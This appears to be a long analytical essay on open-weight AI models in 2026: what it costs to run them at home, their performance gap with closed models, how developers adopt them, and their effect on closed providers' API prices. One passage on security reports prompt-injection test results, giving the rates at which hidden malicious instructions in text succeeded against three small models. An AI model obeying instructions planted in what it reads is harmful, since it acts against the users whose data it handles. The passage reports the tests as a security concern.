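Someone who has never typed a command can run a model with a free desktop program such as LM Studio, which offers a list of models and a download button. Beginners who struggled with PGP had to understand what a key was. Users can chat with a local model without understanding parameters, though they do need to know whether the model will fit in their computer's memory.

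### The memory rule

A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed. Eight bits make one byte, so the memory needed is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, so at 16 bits it needs about 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory, more than any gaming graphics card has. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding each parameter so that it takes fewer bits, like recording a height to the nearest centimetre instead of the nearest millimetre. At 4 bits, Muse Glimmer needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 15 GB. Rounding can make a model worse, but SiliconANGLE reports that Meta found "minimal to no degradation" when the quantized Muse Glimmer did agentic tasks, which are multi-step jobs in which a model uses other software.

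Larger models are too big for ordinary PCs even at 4 bits. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and needs 408 GB by the rule. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1,400 GB.

Real files are somewhat bigger. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so these formats also store a scale for each small group of parameters, and they usually keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Muse Glimmer takes just under 20 GB. Muse Spark Open takes about 493 GB according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, and Kimi K3 about 1.56 TB according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, and needs more as the conversation gets longer.

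Memory also limits speed. To produce one token, the chip must read every parameter that the calculation uses. For a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that is 15 GB per token. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and Narayan's account of two years' work on local AI by Stanford's Hazy Research group, gives the memory speed of Apple's chips as around 500 GB a second. That allows at most 33 tokens, or about 25 words, a second, which is faster than people read but slow for an agent that has to write thousands of lines of code. Data-centre chips read memory ten to sixteen times as fast as Apple's.

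The largest models avoid part of this problem with a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the model. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, or 21 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Apple's fastest desktop, the M5 Ultra version of the Mac Studio, reads 1.2 TB from memory a second, so it could generate at most 57 tokens a second. If every token used all the parameters, the limit would be about three. The whole model still has to fit in memory, because the next token may need a different part.

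### What the machines cost in late 2026

| Model | Parameters | Memory by the rule, at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 2.3 GB | Laptop with 8 to 12 GB | Nothing for many laptop owners |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | Mac with 32 GB, or graphics card with at least 24 GB | From nothing, for those who own one, to $6,000 or more for a new card |
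| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each | $44,600 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Server with eight data-centre chips | Several hundred thousand dollars |

The laptop figure comes from *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026), a guide by the retailer ModemGuides. The guide also recommends a 32 GB Mac or a 24 GB graphics card for models about the size of Muse Glimmer. Apple's computers suit local AI because their graphics processor (GPU) can use nearly all of the machine's memory, while the GPU in most PCs is fast only when it uses the memory on its own card.

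The RTX 5090, with 32 GB, is the only current Nvidia gaming card with more than 16 GB of memory, which is slightly too little for Muse Glimmer. Its list price is $1,999, but the cheapest one on sale in America cost $4,900 in August 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). In mid-November, the cheapest air-cooled versions at Newegg cost at least three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Even the 16 GB RTX 5080, which has a list price of $999, cost $1,799 at the end of November. *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (Kampman, 2026) presented that as a bargain.

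Rising memory prices account for much of the increase. Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti with 8 GB or 16 GB of memory. The 16 GB version was meant to cost $50 more, but by August it cost $230 more. Graphics card prices then rose another 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Apple charged $9,499 for a Mac Studio with 512 GB in 2025 and now charges $22,299, of which $15,500 is for raising the memory from 96 GB to 512 GB. Memory is scarce largely because AI data centres are buying it faster than manufacturers can add capacity. As companies such as OpenAI and Google expand, they therefore make it more expensive for their users to switch to local models.

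Someone who needs less can buy a Mac Studio with the slower M5 Max chip, which starts at $2,499 and can have up to 128 GB of memory at extra cost, according to *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (Evans, 2026). That much memory can hold a model of about 200 billion parameters, which takes 100 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Running the largest models at home is hard to justify on cost. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the two Mac Studios as a way to run such a model at home, and describes it fixing bugs in a phone app and editing video with no outside help. But Muse Spark Open is also available as a hosted open model, which a cloud company runs and charges for by the token. According to Fernandez's *Muse Spark Open* (2026), three such services charge $1.25 per million tokens the model reads and $4.25 per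 million it writes.

Apple reports a speed of more than 36 tokens a second on four linked Mac Studios. Four machines with 256 GB of memory each can also hold the model, and cost about $43,000. Running day and night at that speed, they would generate 3.1 million tokens a day. Generating the same number on a rented model would cost about $13, so the machines would take about nine years to pay for themselves, before electricity. Coding agents read far more tokens than they write, so heavy users would recover the price sooner, as would anyone running several requests at once. Few individuals come close to using that many tokens.

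For an ordinary user, a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would take 25 years to cost as much as a $6,000 graphics card. Local AI saves money mainly for people who already own a suitable machine, often because they play games or edit video.

Kimi K3 is impractical to run at home. Its developer recommends linking at least 64 AI chips. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the GPU rental company Vast.ai, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run it, but many teams couldn't afford one. Downloading the files over a 100-megabit home connection would take about 35 hours.

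### Two gaps behind the closed models

Headlines about open-weight models catching up usually refer to models like Kimi K3, which people can't run at home. Mozilla compared released models on 1 September 2026 using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Hardware | Best open-weight model's distance from the top closed model |
|---|---|
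| Any, including many linked chips | 3 points |
| One server | 10 points |
| One GPU | 23 points |

A single data-centre GPU can have nine times the memory of an RTX 5090, so the gap for a household could be more than 23 points.

Mozilla also measures the first gap in time, citing the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks each can complete, is 4.4 months. Even with so short a lag, closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long. Some open models also still struggle with long documents. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

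Open models small enough to run at home trail the leading proprietary models by more than the largest open models do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work done through typed commands, the open model Kimi K3 scored 88.3, close to the 88.8 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Hugging Face's comparison of three models that fit on one graphics card, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored highest on the same test at 60.7, 28 points behind Sol. Muse Glimmer scored 51.7 and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 43.4.

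Saad-Falcon and Narayan are more optimistic about everyday use. They estimate that local models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. Their group tested over 20 local models on more than a million queries drawn from real chats and academic tests. For 88.7% of the standalone questions, at least one model answered correctly. But a user would have to know which model to ask, and the best single model answered 71.3% correctly in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. The study counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters at a time, which can include mixtures of experts too big for most laptops. The group also develops software for local AI, so it has some interest in the result.

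These findings are consistent if one separates answering questions from carrying out tasks. A model running on a good laptop can now answer most questions people type into a chatbot. Saad-Falcon and Narayan found that local models are almost as good as closed ones at chat and simple retrieval, but that closed models keep an advantage in coding and browser-based tasks. This is a problem for the idea that a skilled minority can check dominant providers by leaving them, because the people most able to run a model at home are programmers, and coding is one of the things home models do worst. A programmer who moved to Linux in 2005 gave up games and office software but got better tools for his own work, whereas one who moves to a local model in 2026 gets worse tools.

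### How many people run a model at home

Nobody has a reliable count of these users, since local models can run without sending usage data. Hugging Face publishes download figures, and Hugging Face (2026) uses activity on the site to describe which countries and kinds of model are gaining ground. Downloads are useful for describing those trends, but they are a poor measure of how many people use local models. They can overcount users because a company's servers may download the same model each time they restart, an automated test may download it hundreds of times a day, and hobbyists download many models but keep few. They can also undercount users, since one engineer can download a file once and share it with a whole department.

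Usage figures from hosting services have the opposite weakness, because they miss models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many different models, has reported that small models are losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post by Mozilla's AI company, objects that small models are the ones people run locally, where OpenRouter doesn't count them. The objection is sound, but it shows only that local use may be large. Counting the users of local AI programs wouldn't settle how large, because Ollama, one of the most popular, also offers models in the cloud and provides Kimi K3 only that way.

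A rough estimate is that 5 to 20 million people run AI models on their own hardware. The world has about 50 million developers. If two in five are adding AI features to software, and 79% of those use open-weight models, as in the developer survey described below, then about 16 million developers use such models. If half of them run one on their own machine, that makes 8 million. Hobbyists, students and people with confidential files, such as lawyers and activists, might add several million more. The share who run models themselves is a guess, so the estimate can't be much more precise.

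More than a billion people use AI, and it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Local users would be between 0.5% and 2% of AI users. That is a smaller share than Linux has among home computers, and about the same as the number of Signal users relative to WhatsApp users. Many people also have a small model that Apple or Google put on their phone, but they haven't left a dominant provider by using it.

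### Trying an open model and relying on one

The best evidence about what stops people from running models themselves comes from a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData and Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open-weight models, including half of all respondents who also used closed ones. The other 21% used only closed models. The 79% includes developers who used hosted open models, so it overstates how many ran the models themselves.

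Of the developers who used open models, 51% had put them into production, meaning into a product or system that people rely on, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. The gap is narrower among all the developers surveyed, because more of them had used open models. Multiplying usage rates by production rates suggests that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

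The reasons for the difference were mostly practical. Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the challenges of using open models.

| Challenge | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
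| No major challenges | 12% |

Model quality was among the least common complaints. Developers cite cost as a reason both for and against open models. Business Standard (2026) reports that 30% of the developers who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason, and 28% gave privacy. Both views of cost can be right. An open model costs less per token when a hosting company runs it or when a firm keeps its own machines busy, but a firm that buys servers pays for them even when they sit idle.

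Among professional developers, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises had closed models in production. For open models, the shares were 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the obstacle to using open models, because large companies have both and their use is barely higher. It recommends better software for hosting, updating and connecting models. But large companies may use more closed models because they are easier to approve, even if open models are no harder for them to run than for small firms. Large companies often buy closed models through a cloud supplier they already have a contract with, and these packages include the security certificates their lawyers ask for.

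That pattern resembles Munich's more than the victory of Linux on servers. A large company's engineers can run an open-weight model, but the models change every few months, and each change may break something that worked. A company using its own servers also takes over work that a closed provider does unseen, such as watching for attacks. In one test for Hugging Face's comparison, text that the models had to read contained hidden malicious instructions. These attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, Gemma 25.6% and Qwen 40.3%. A household that lets a local assistant read its email has no security team to notice such attacks.

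### Leaving without anyone's consent

Local AI does avoid the two problems that defeated PGP and home email servers. A person who writes with a local model doesn't need her correspondents to have one, and no receiving company can reject her letter for having been drafted on her laptop, because it is an ordinary letter. Desktop Linux and Firefox were the only other alternatives to a dominant provider that people could use as independently, and both needed software companies or web designers to support them, whereas a local model depends on others mainly for its tools.

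People who pay for ChatGPT get web search, file storage, voice, image generation and a phone app that remembers earlier conversations, as well as the model itself. A local model has no information about events after its training. To let it search the web, its owner has to connect it to a search service, which then receives the queries. Saad-Falcon and Narayan argue that by late 2025 this surrounding software had become the main obstacle to personal use. They have released OpenJarvis, a free package that includes eight ready-made assistants and works with several local and closed models. It makes the set-up easier, but the owner still has to keep the computer switched on to use it from a phone.

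Hardware differs from the barriers in the earlier cases because skill doesn't remove it. The calculation of the minimum usability of an alternative assumed that the most skilled person could switch at no cost. Suppose instead that everyone who leaves must also spend 3 on hardware. With a highest switching cost of 10, the incumbent's best price rises from 6 to 7.5, and the share who leave falls from 40% to 25%. Some of the people who stay are experts who could otherwise have switched but are deterred by the cost of hardware.

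Many people who run a model at home keep their subscription. Saad-Falcon and Narayan recommend this arrangement. In one of their experiments, a closed model divided a question about long documents into small pieces, a local model read the documents, and the closed model combined the answers. This kept 97.9% of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o alone and cost 5.7 times less. The provider loses revenue but keeps the customer, and can raise the price of the part she can't do without.

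A provider that loses 1% of its users to home computers has little reason to treat the other 99% differently. Open models hosted by other companies could put far more pressure on it. Seven services offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it, and a developer can often move to one of them by changing a few lines of code, without needing his own graphics card or server. He still has to trust the hosting company with his data, as he did the closed provider, but he can choose among several companies that run the same model and compete on price.

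## Open-weight models and the prices of closed providers

When a firm builds AI into its own software, it usually pays for the model by the token. The software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a channel for programs. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that firms will adopt rented open-weight models much faster than they learn to run their own. If open models restrain OpenAI and Anthropic at all, they are most likely to do so in the API market.

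A firm's bill can fall because it moves to a cheaper model, or because its provider cuts the price of the one it already uses. Only the price cut helps customers who keep using the same model, and many figures on falling AI prices don't separate the two effects.

### Switching by changing one line

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a routing service like OpenRouter's, which gives a developer one account for hundreds of models. Each request includes the model's name, so a developer can switch from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek by changing one line. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that customers often make such changes. Of the teams that sent more than 10 million tokens through the service in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter.

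Big users rarely choose just one model. According to Constellation Research, teams on Vercel that make 100 to 1,000 requests a month use one model on average, while those that make more than 10 million use 35. A team with many models can send its hardest problems to an expensive one and repetitive steps to a cheap one, so a provider can lose half of a customer's tokens and still keep the customer.

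Switching models still takes some work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that providers have their own formats for letting a model use tools, so developers have to adapt their software. A careful firm also tests whether the cheaper model does the work well enough. But switching appears easier than moving offices to Linux, which took Munich ten years. Taboga, the Bank of Italy economist, cites a start-up called Lindy that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

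### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late January 2025. Their share was 62% a year later, but fell to 23% by late July 2026. Their weekly volume still grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total traffic grew even faster.

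The shift has continued since. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens a week, so traffic to closed models still rose from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. Closed models also accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

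The split between tokens and money is wider on Vercel's service.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price paid per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | – |
| May | 17% for DeepSeek alone | Under 4% | Up almost 20% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | Flat |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Down 13.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% | Down 23.2% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's monthly reports, including *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) for May and *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June. The August shares come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the August price comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). In mid-October, heise online reported in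 *Vercel-Index* (2026) that open models had passed 70% of tokens.

Vercel counts as open-weight only the tokens that four Chinese developers serve themselves, so it misses open models from other companies and other hosts. A larger bias overstates the open-weight share, because people who sign up for a routing service want to be able to switch. A bank that buys Claude under a yearly contract sends its tokens straight to Anthropic or its cloud supplier, so neither Vercel nor OpenRouter counts them. Tokens are also a poor measure of how much people rely on a model, because agents reread their earlier work at every step. OpenRouter's average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request.

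The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, by contrast, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of American firms' use of models through APIs. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which came top of its ranking, and its survey predates the surge of open models on the routing services. Even so, the survey is probably the better guide to large companies. Both figures can be right if open models have spread almost entirely among developers who shop around.

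Until the end of July 2026, most of the savings went to developers who switched to cheaper models. Vercel calculated that the average price in July would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the whole 13.6% fall came from customers changing which models they used. Some customers moved to a cheaper model from the same company. In June, customers paid about 12% more per token for closed frontier models than in May.

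### The price cuts

The closed providers then began to cut their own prices. Woolf (2026) gives the dates and prices, in dollars per million tokens, in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Date | Model | Reading | Rereading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 30 June | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
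| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 4 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
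| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |

Sonnet 5's price began as a temporary offer, and Anthropic made it permanent in August. The rereading column matters most for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Providers charge the lower rereading price for text they have recently processed. Woolf estimates that rereading makes up 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token spending. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5 for reading and writing but 60% less for rereading, so he puts the total saving at 40% to 60%.

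These cuts reached every firm that bought the models, including those that had never heard of DeepSeek. The cuts are discipline in the full sense if open models caused them, but falling costs and the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic are other possible causes.

### Luna and DeepSeek

The case that open models push down closed providers' prices is strongest for Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model. DeepSeek released its open model V4 Flash in April at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. At launch, Luna cost seven times as much per token read and 21 times as much per token written. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, about three weeks after the model went on sale. Such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

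Alongside the price cut, OpenAI published a chart comparing models by quality and cost per task. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro on that chart. OpenAI had therefore compared itself with an open-weight rival and priced its model to come out ahead. By September, GPT-6 Luna cost less for input than V4 Flash had in April and less than twice as much for output, though cached input still cost more than three times as much. Some cheap rivals were closed models, such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* also names.

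OpenAI itself gave a different reason for the price cut, greater efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes one project that cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and another that produced over 15% more tokens from the same amount of computing. If the two gains combine, they lower the cost of a token by about 30%. That would cover an 80% price cut only if Luna's launch price was at least three and a half times what it cost to run. Otherwise OpenAI must have made further savings, as it says it did, or been prepared to lose money. It also had good reason to raise prices. A Chinese commentary by 研外之意, *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, puts its operating loss for the first quarter of 2026 at $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion.

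AI prices also usually fall too slowly to explain the cut. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced ones every 1.55 years. At those rates, an 80% fall takes two and a half to three and a half years. The estimates fit the data only loosely, but Luna's price fell about thirty times as fast. Lower costs made the cut affordable, and DeepSeek is the best explanation of why OpenAI passed on so much of the savings so soon.

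### Rivalry higher up the range

Open models explain less about the price of stronger models. On 15 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a 75% price cut for the company's flagship. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) presented this as a reply to both Claude and cheap Chinese models. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20% and left the price of Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, unchanged. Sol's price fell later, as OpenAI and Anthropic responded to each other. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 came out within hours of each other on 22 September. A week later, OpenAI cut its price for rereading text to 5% of its price for reading it the first time, the same ratio as Anthropic's.

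Both companies said on 22 September that they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, describes a price war between the two. The article also mentions growing competition from open-weight models. Business customers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said both open models and the cheaper closed ones had reduced their costs. Open models may have hastened the cuts to Sol and Opus, but two rich companies competing for the same customers would probably have made them anyway.

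At the top of the range, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have the same input and output prices, and Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic did cut the price of rereading input by 75%. No open model was as good, so Anthropic's main competitor at that level was OpenAI.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open models limit what closed providers can charge even if no customer moves, because everyone knows what the alternative costs. That matches the earlier calculation, in which nobody left and the price was still low. In 2026, however, a great many tokens moved before Luna's price fell. The threat alone was not enough to lower the price of Opus right away. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, a model of similar quality. Eight days later Anthropic released the better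 Opus 5 at the same price as Opus 4.8, and it kept that price for two more months.

Du looked for the same effect over a longer period and found that prices began to fall faster in May 2024. That month DeepSeek released its V2 model at $0.14 per million tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, its new best model, at $5, down from $30 for the original GPT-4. Du attributes the change to competition. But the two releases came a week apart, too close together for GPT-4o to have been a response to V2, and Du's test used 60 price records collected by hand.

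### Prices that rose

Open models can become more expensive too. In August 2025, DeepSeek announced that it would end its night-time discounts and roughly double the price of input tokens for its chat model. It cut its prices again that September, when it had a more efficient model. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sell on Vercel for more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token, and they account for nearly all of July's growth in open models' share of spending.

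The developer of an open model has less freedom to raise prices than a closed provider, because other companies can host the model and charge less. Taboga notes that the cost of renting chips limits what DeepSeek could charge for R1. This competition protects the customers of an open model much better than a promise from its developer would. It protects the customers of a closed model only if they see the open one as a substitute.

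### The premium that customers still pay

Many customers who could switch to cheaper open models don't. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. As Taboga reports their results, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, at an average of $1.86 per million against $0.23 for open models, although open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. They estimated that moving suitable work to open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Switching is easiest on OpenRouter, so inertia or ignorance should matter least there. By late 2026, OpenRouter's customers had moved most of their tokens to open models but still spent most of their money on closed ones.

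*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Because the study compared different models, and better models usually cost more, its result hides how customers react when the price of a single model changes. If customers responded that weakly, Luna's price cut would have raised its use by about a tenth and cut its revenue by 78%, which would have made it a bad decision for OpenAI. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites work by Demirer and colleagues that found the opposite pattern over time, with open models gaining and losing share as their relative price and ability changed.

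Taboga explains the premium by what surrounds a model, the complements that a company doesn't give away when it publishes the parameters.

1. Closed providers sell a working system. It includes software that breaks a task into steps and recovers from errors, connections to browsers and databases, an up-to-date search index, servers, and guarantees of security and support. A hosting company supplies the servers and perhaps the guarantees, but the customer has to find or build the rest.
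2. Customers have set up their work around one provider. Their chat histories, coding tools and access permissions don't move easily, and their tests suit the habits of a particular model.
3. Providers sell a range of models that differ in speed, price and style, and in whether they handle images or sound. A rival that matches one of them replaces only that one.
4. Banks, hospitals and public bodies want a supplier they can hold to a contract. Many also distrust Chinese companies, whose government can demand their data. An American host removes most of that second worry, because the customer's data never goes to China.
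5. Every conversation gives the provider corrections and preferences to train on. Taboga thinks the value of this data is uncertain, since a rival may be able to recover much of it by training on the closed model's answers.

Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough servers to run the model for everyone who wanted it.

The complements protect some providers better than others. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's service but supplied 30% of the tokens. Its average token cost 4.4 times as much as one from the other developers, up from 3.4 times in June. Vercel concludes that price competition was happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it." Anthropic had no very cheap model, and until September it accepted losing customers who cared mainly about price, much as Microsoft had done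 with Windows 98.

### What investors expected

Share prices are a separate indication of which companies open models threaten most. Taboga compared how markets moved after the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, reading and writing | $0.55 and $2.19 | $3 and $15 |
| OpenAI's closest model at the time | $15 and $60 | $5 and $30 |
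| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI, futures on its shares | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, futures on its shares | – | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |

DeepSeek said it had trained its model for a small fraction of what American companies spent, and investors concluded that the industry would need fewer chips. They turned out to be wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Kimi K3 was less of a bargain. It cost 29% less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of tests and was about half as fast. The heaviest losses fell on MiniMax and Zhipu, Chinese companies that also sell open-weight models but don't have a search engine, a cloud business or millions of subscribers to fall back on. Investors seem to have thought that a strong open model threatened other open models more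 than it threatened OpenAI. Taboga warns that company results and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices on those days, so the figures can't isolate the effect of either release.

Björkegren studied how interest rates on long-term American government bonds moved around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. These rates partly reflect what investors expect of the economy. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, they typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point if the model was closed and rose by about the same amount if it was open. Neither the models' abilities nor whether an open model came from China explained the difference.

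One possible reason is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI over more firms, which would then borrow to invest in it. Björkegren, who discloses an advisory role at a Microsoft institute, doesn't claim to know the reason. His method assumes that companies don't time releases around other events that move bond markets, and the rise around open releases is harder to tell from chance than the fall around closed ones. At most, his results suggest that investors think it matters who owns a model, and the results can't show that open models lowered anyone's prices.

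### People who pay by the month, or not at all

Most people use AI through a free chatbot or a monthly subscription rather than by buying tokens, and neither option changed much when token prices fell. In July 2026, OpenAI left its subscription prices and usage allowances unchanged. Work done with Luna and Terra began to use less of the allowance, but only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, its tools for programming and longer office tasks. Anthropic also raised its usage limits when it released Opus 5.5. These changes help subscribers who reach their limits, often the programmers most able to leave, but not people who ask ChatGPT a few questions a day.

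Consumers benefited more from open models in early 2025. DeepSeek's free app offered R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and showed users that reasoning, while OpenAI reserved such models for paying customers. Within three weeks of R1's release, OpenAI had given free users a reasoning model, o3-mini, and had begun to show them more of its reasoning. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December but did not promise it to free users until three days after R1's release. The timing makes DeepSeek a likely influence. Like Gmail when it offered a gigabyte of storage in 2004, DeepSeek's app was a free rival that was easy enough for beginners.

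R1 also seems to have changed OpenAI's policy on publishing models. On 31 January 2025 Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and that August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Taboga treats gpt-oss and similar releases from Google and Nvidia as a response to competition from open models, and compares this response with Microsoft's adoption of Linux. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good home computer. OpenAI gave up little by making this concession to people who had left or might leave, because the model was weaker than those in ChatGPT.

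OpenAI has a stronger reason than Anthropic to care what consumers think. Subscriptions bring in more than 60% of its revenue, while businesses provide about 85% of Anthropic's, according to 研外之意. Yet in early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads on American users of ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. Open models were gaining ground quickly at the time, but the people who saw the ads were the least likely to know they could rent an open model.

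Consumers may still gain indirectly, through other companies' apps. In July 2026, Google's share of the tokens that personal-assistant apps sent through Vercel fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. The makers of those apps now pay much less for each answer. Their users will benefit only if competition leads the makers to pass on the savings, as netbook makers probably did with cheap copies of Windows XP.

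## Who can stop the supply of open-weight models

The pressure on AI prices in 2026 came largely from models that a handful of companies chose to publish. Linux never depended on its sponsors to that extent. When a company stopped paying programmers to work on it, others could carry on because the work came in pieces small enough for one person. One man was able to start PGP on his own. A strong language model, however, needs a long training run on thousands of chips, which somebody has to pay for.

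DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million in chip time, excluding salaries, research and failed experiments. Some developers have tried pooling computers instead. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents, but Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters. For now, new open models near the frontier will appear only while some large organisation is willing to pay for them and give them away.

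### Why companies give models away

Several publishers of open models make their money from products that the models' users need, such as chips or cloud computing. Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote that open models let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own. He counted more than 500 models that Nvidia had published. Users of open models need computing power, and Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that wider use of these models could raise Nvidia's chip sales. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has a large cloud business that can rent computers to firms that use Qwen.

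Google publishes a family of small models called Gemma and keeps its flagship, Gemini, closed. Gemma is much weaker than the best closed models, so it probably takes few customers from Gemini.

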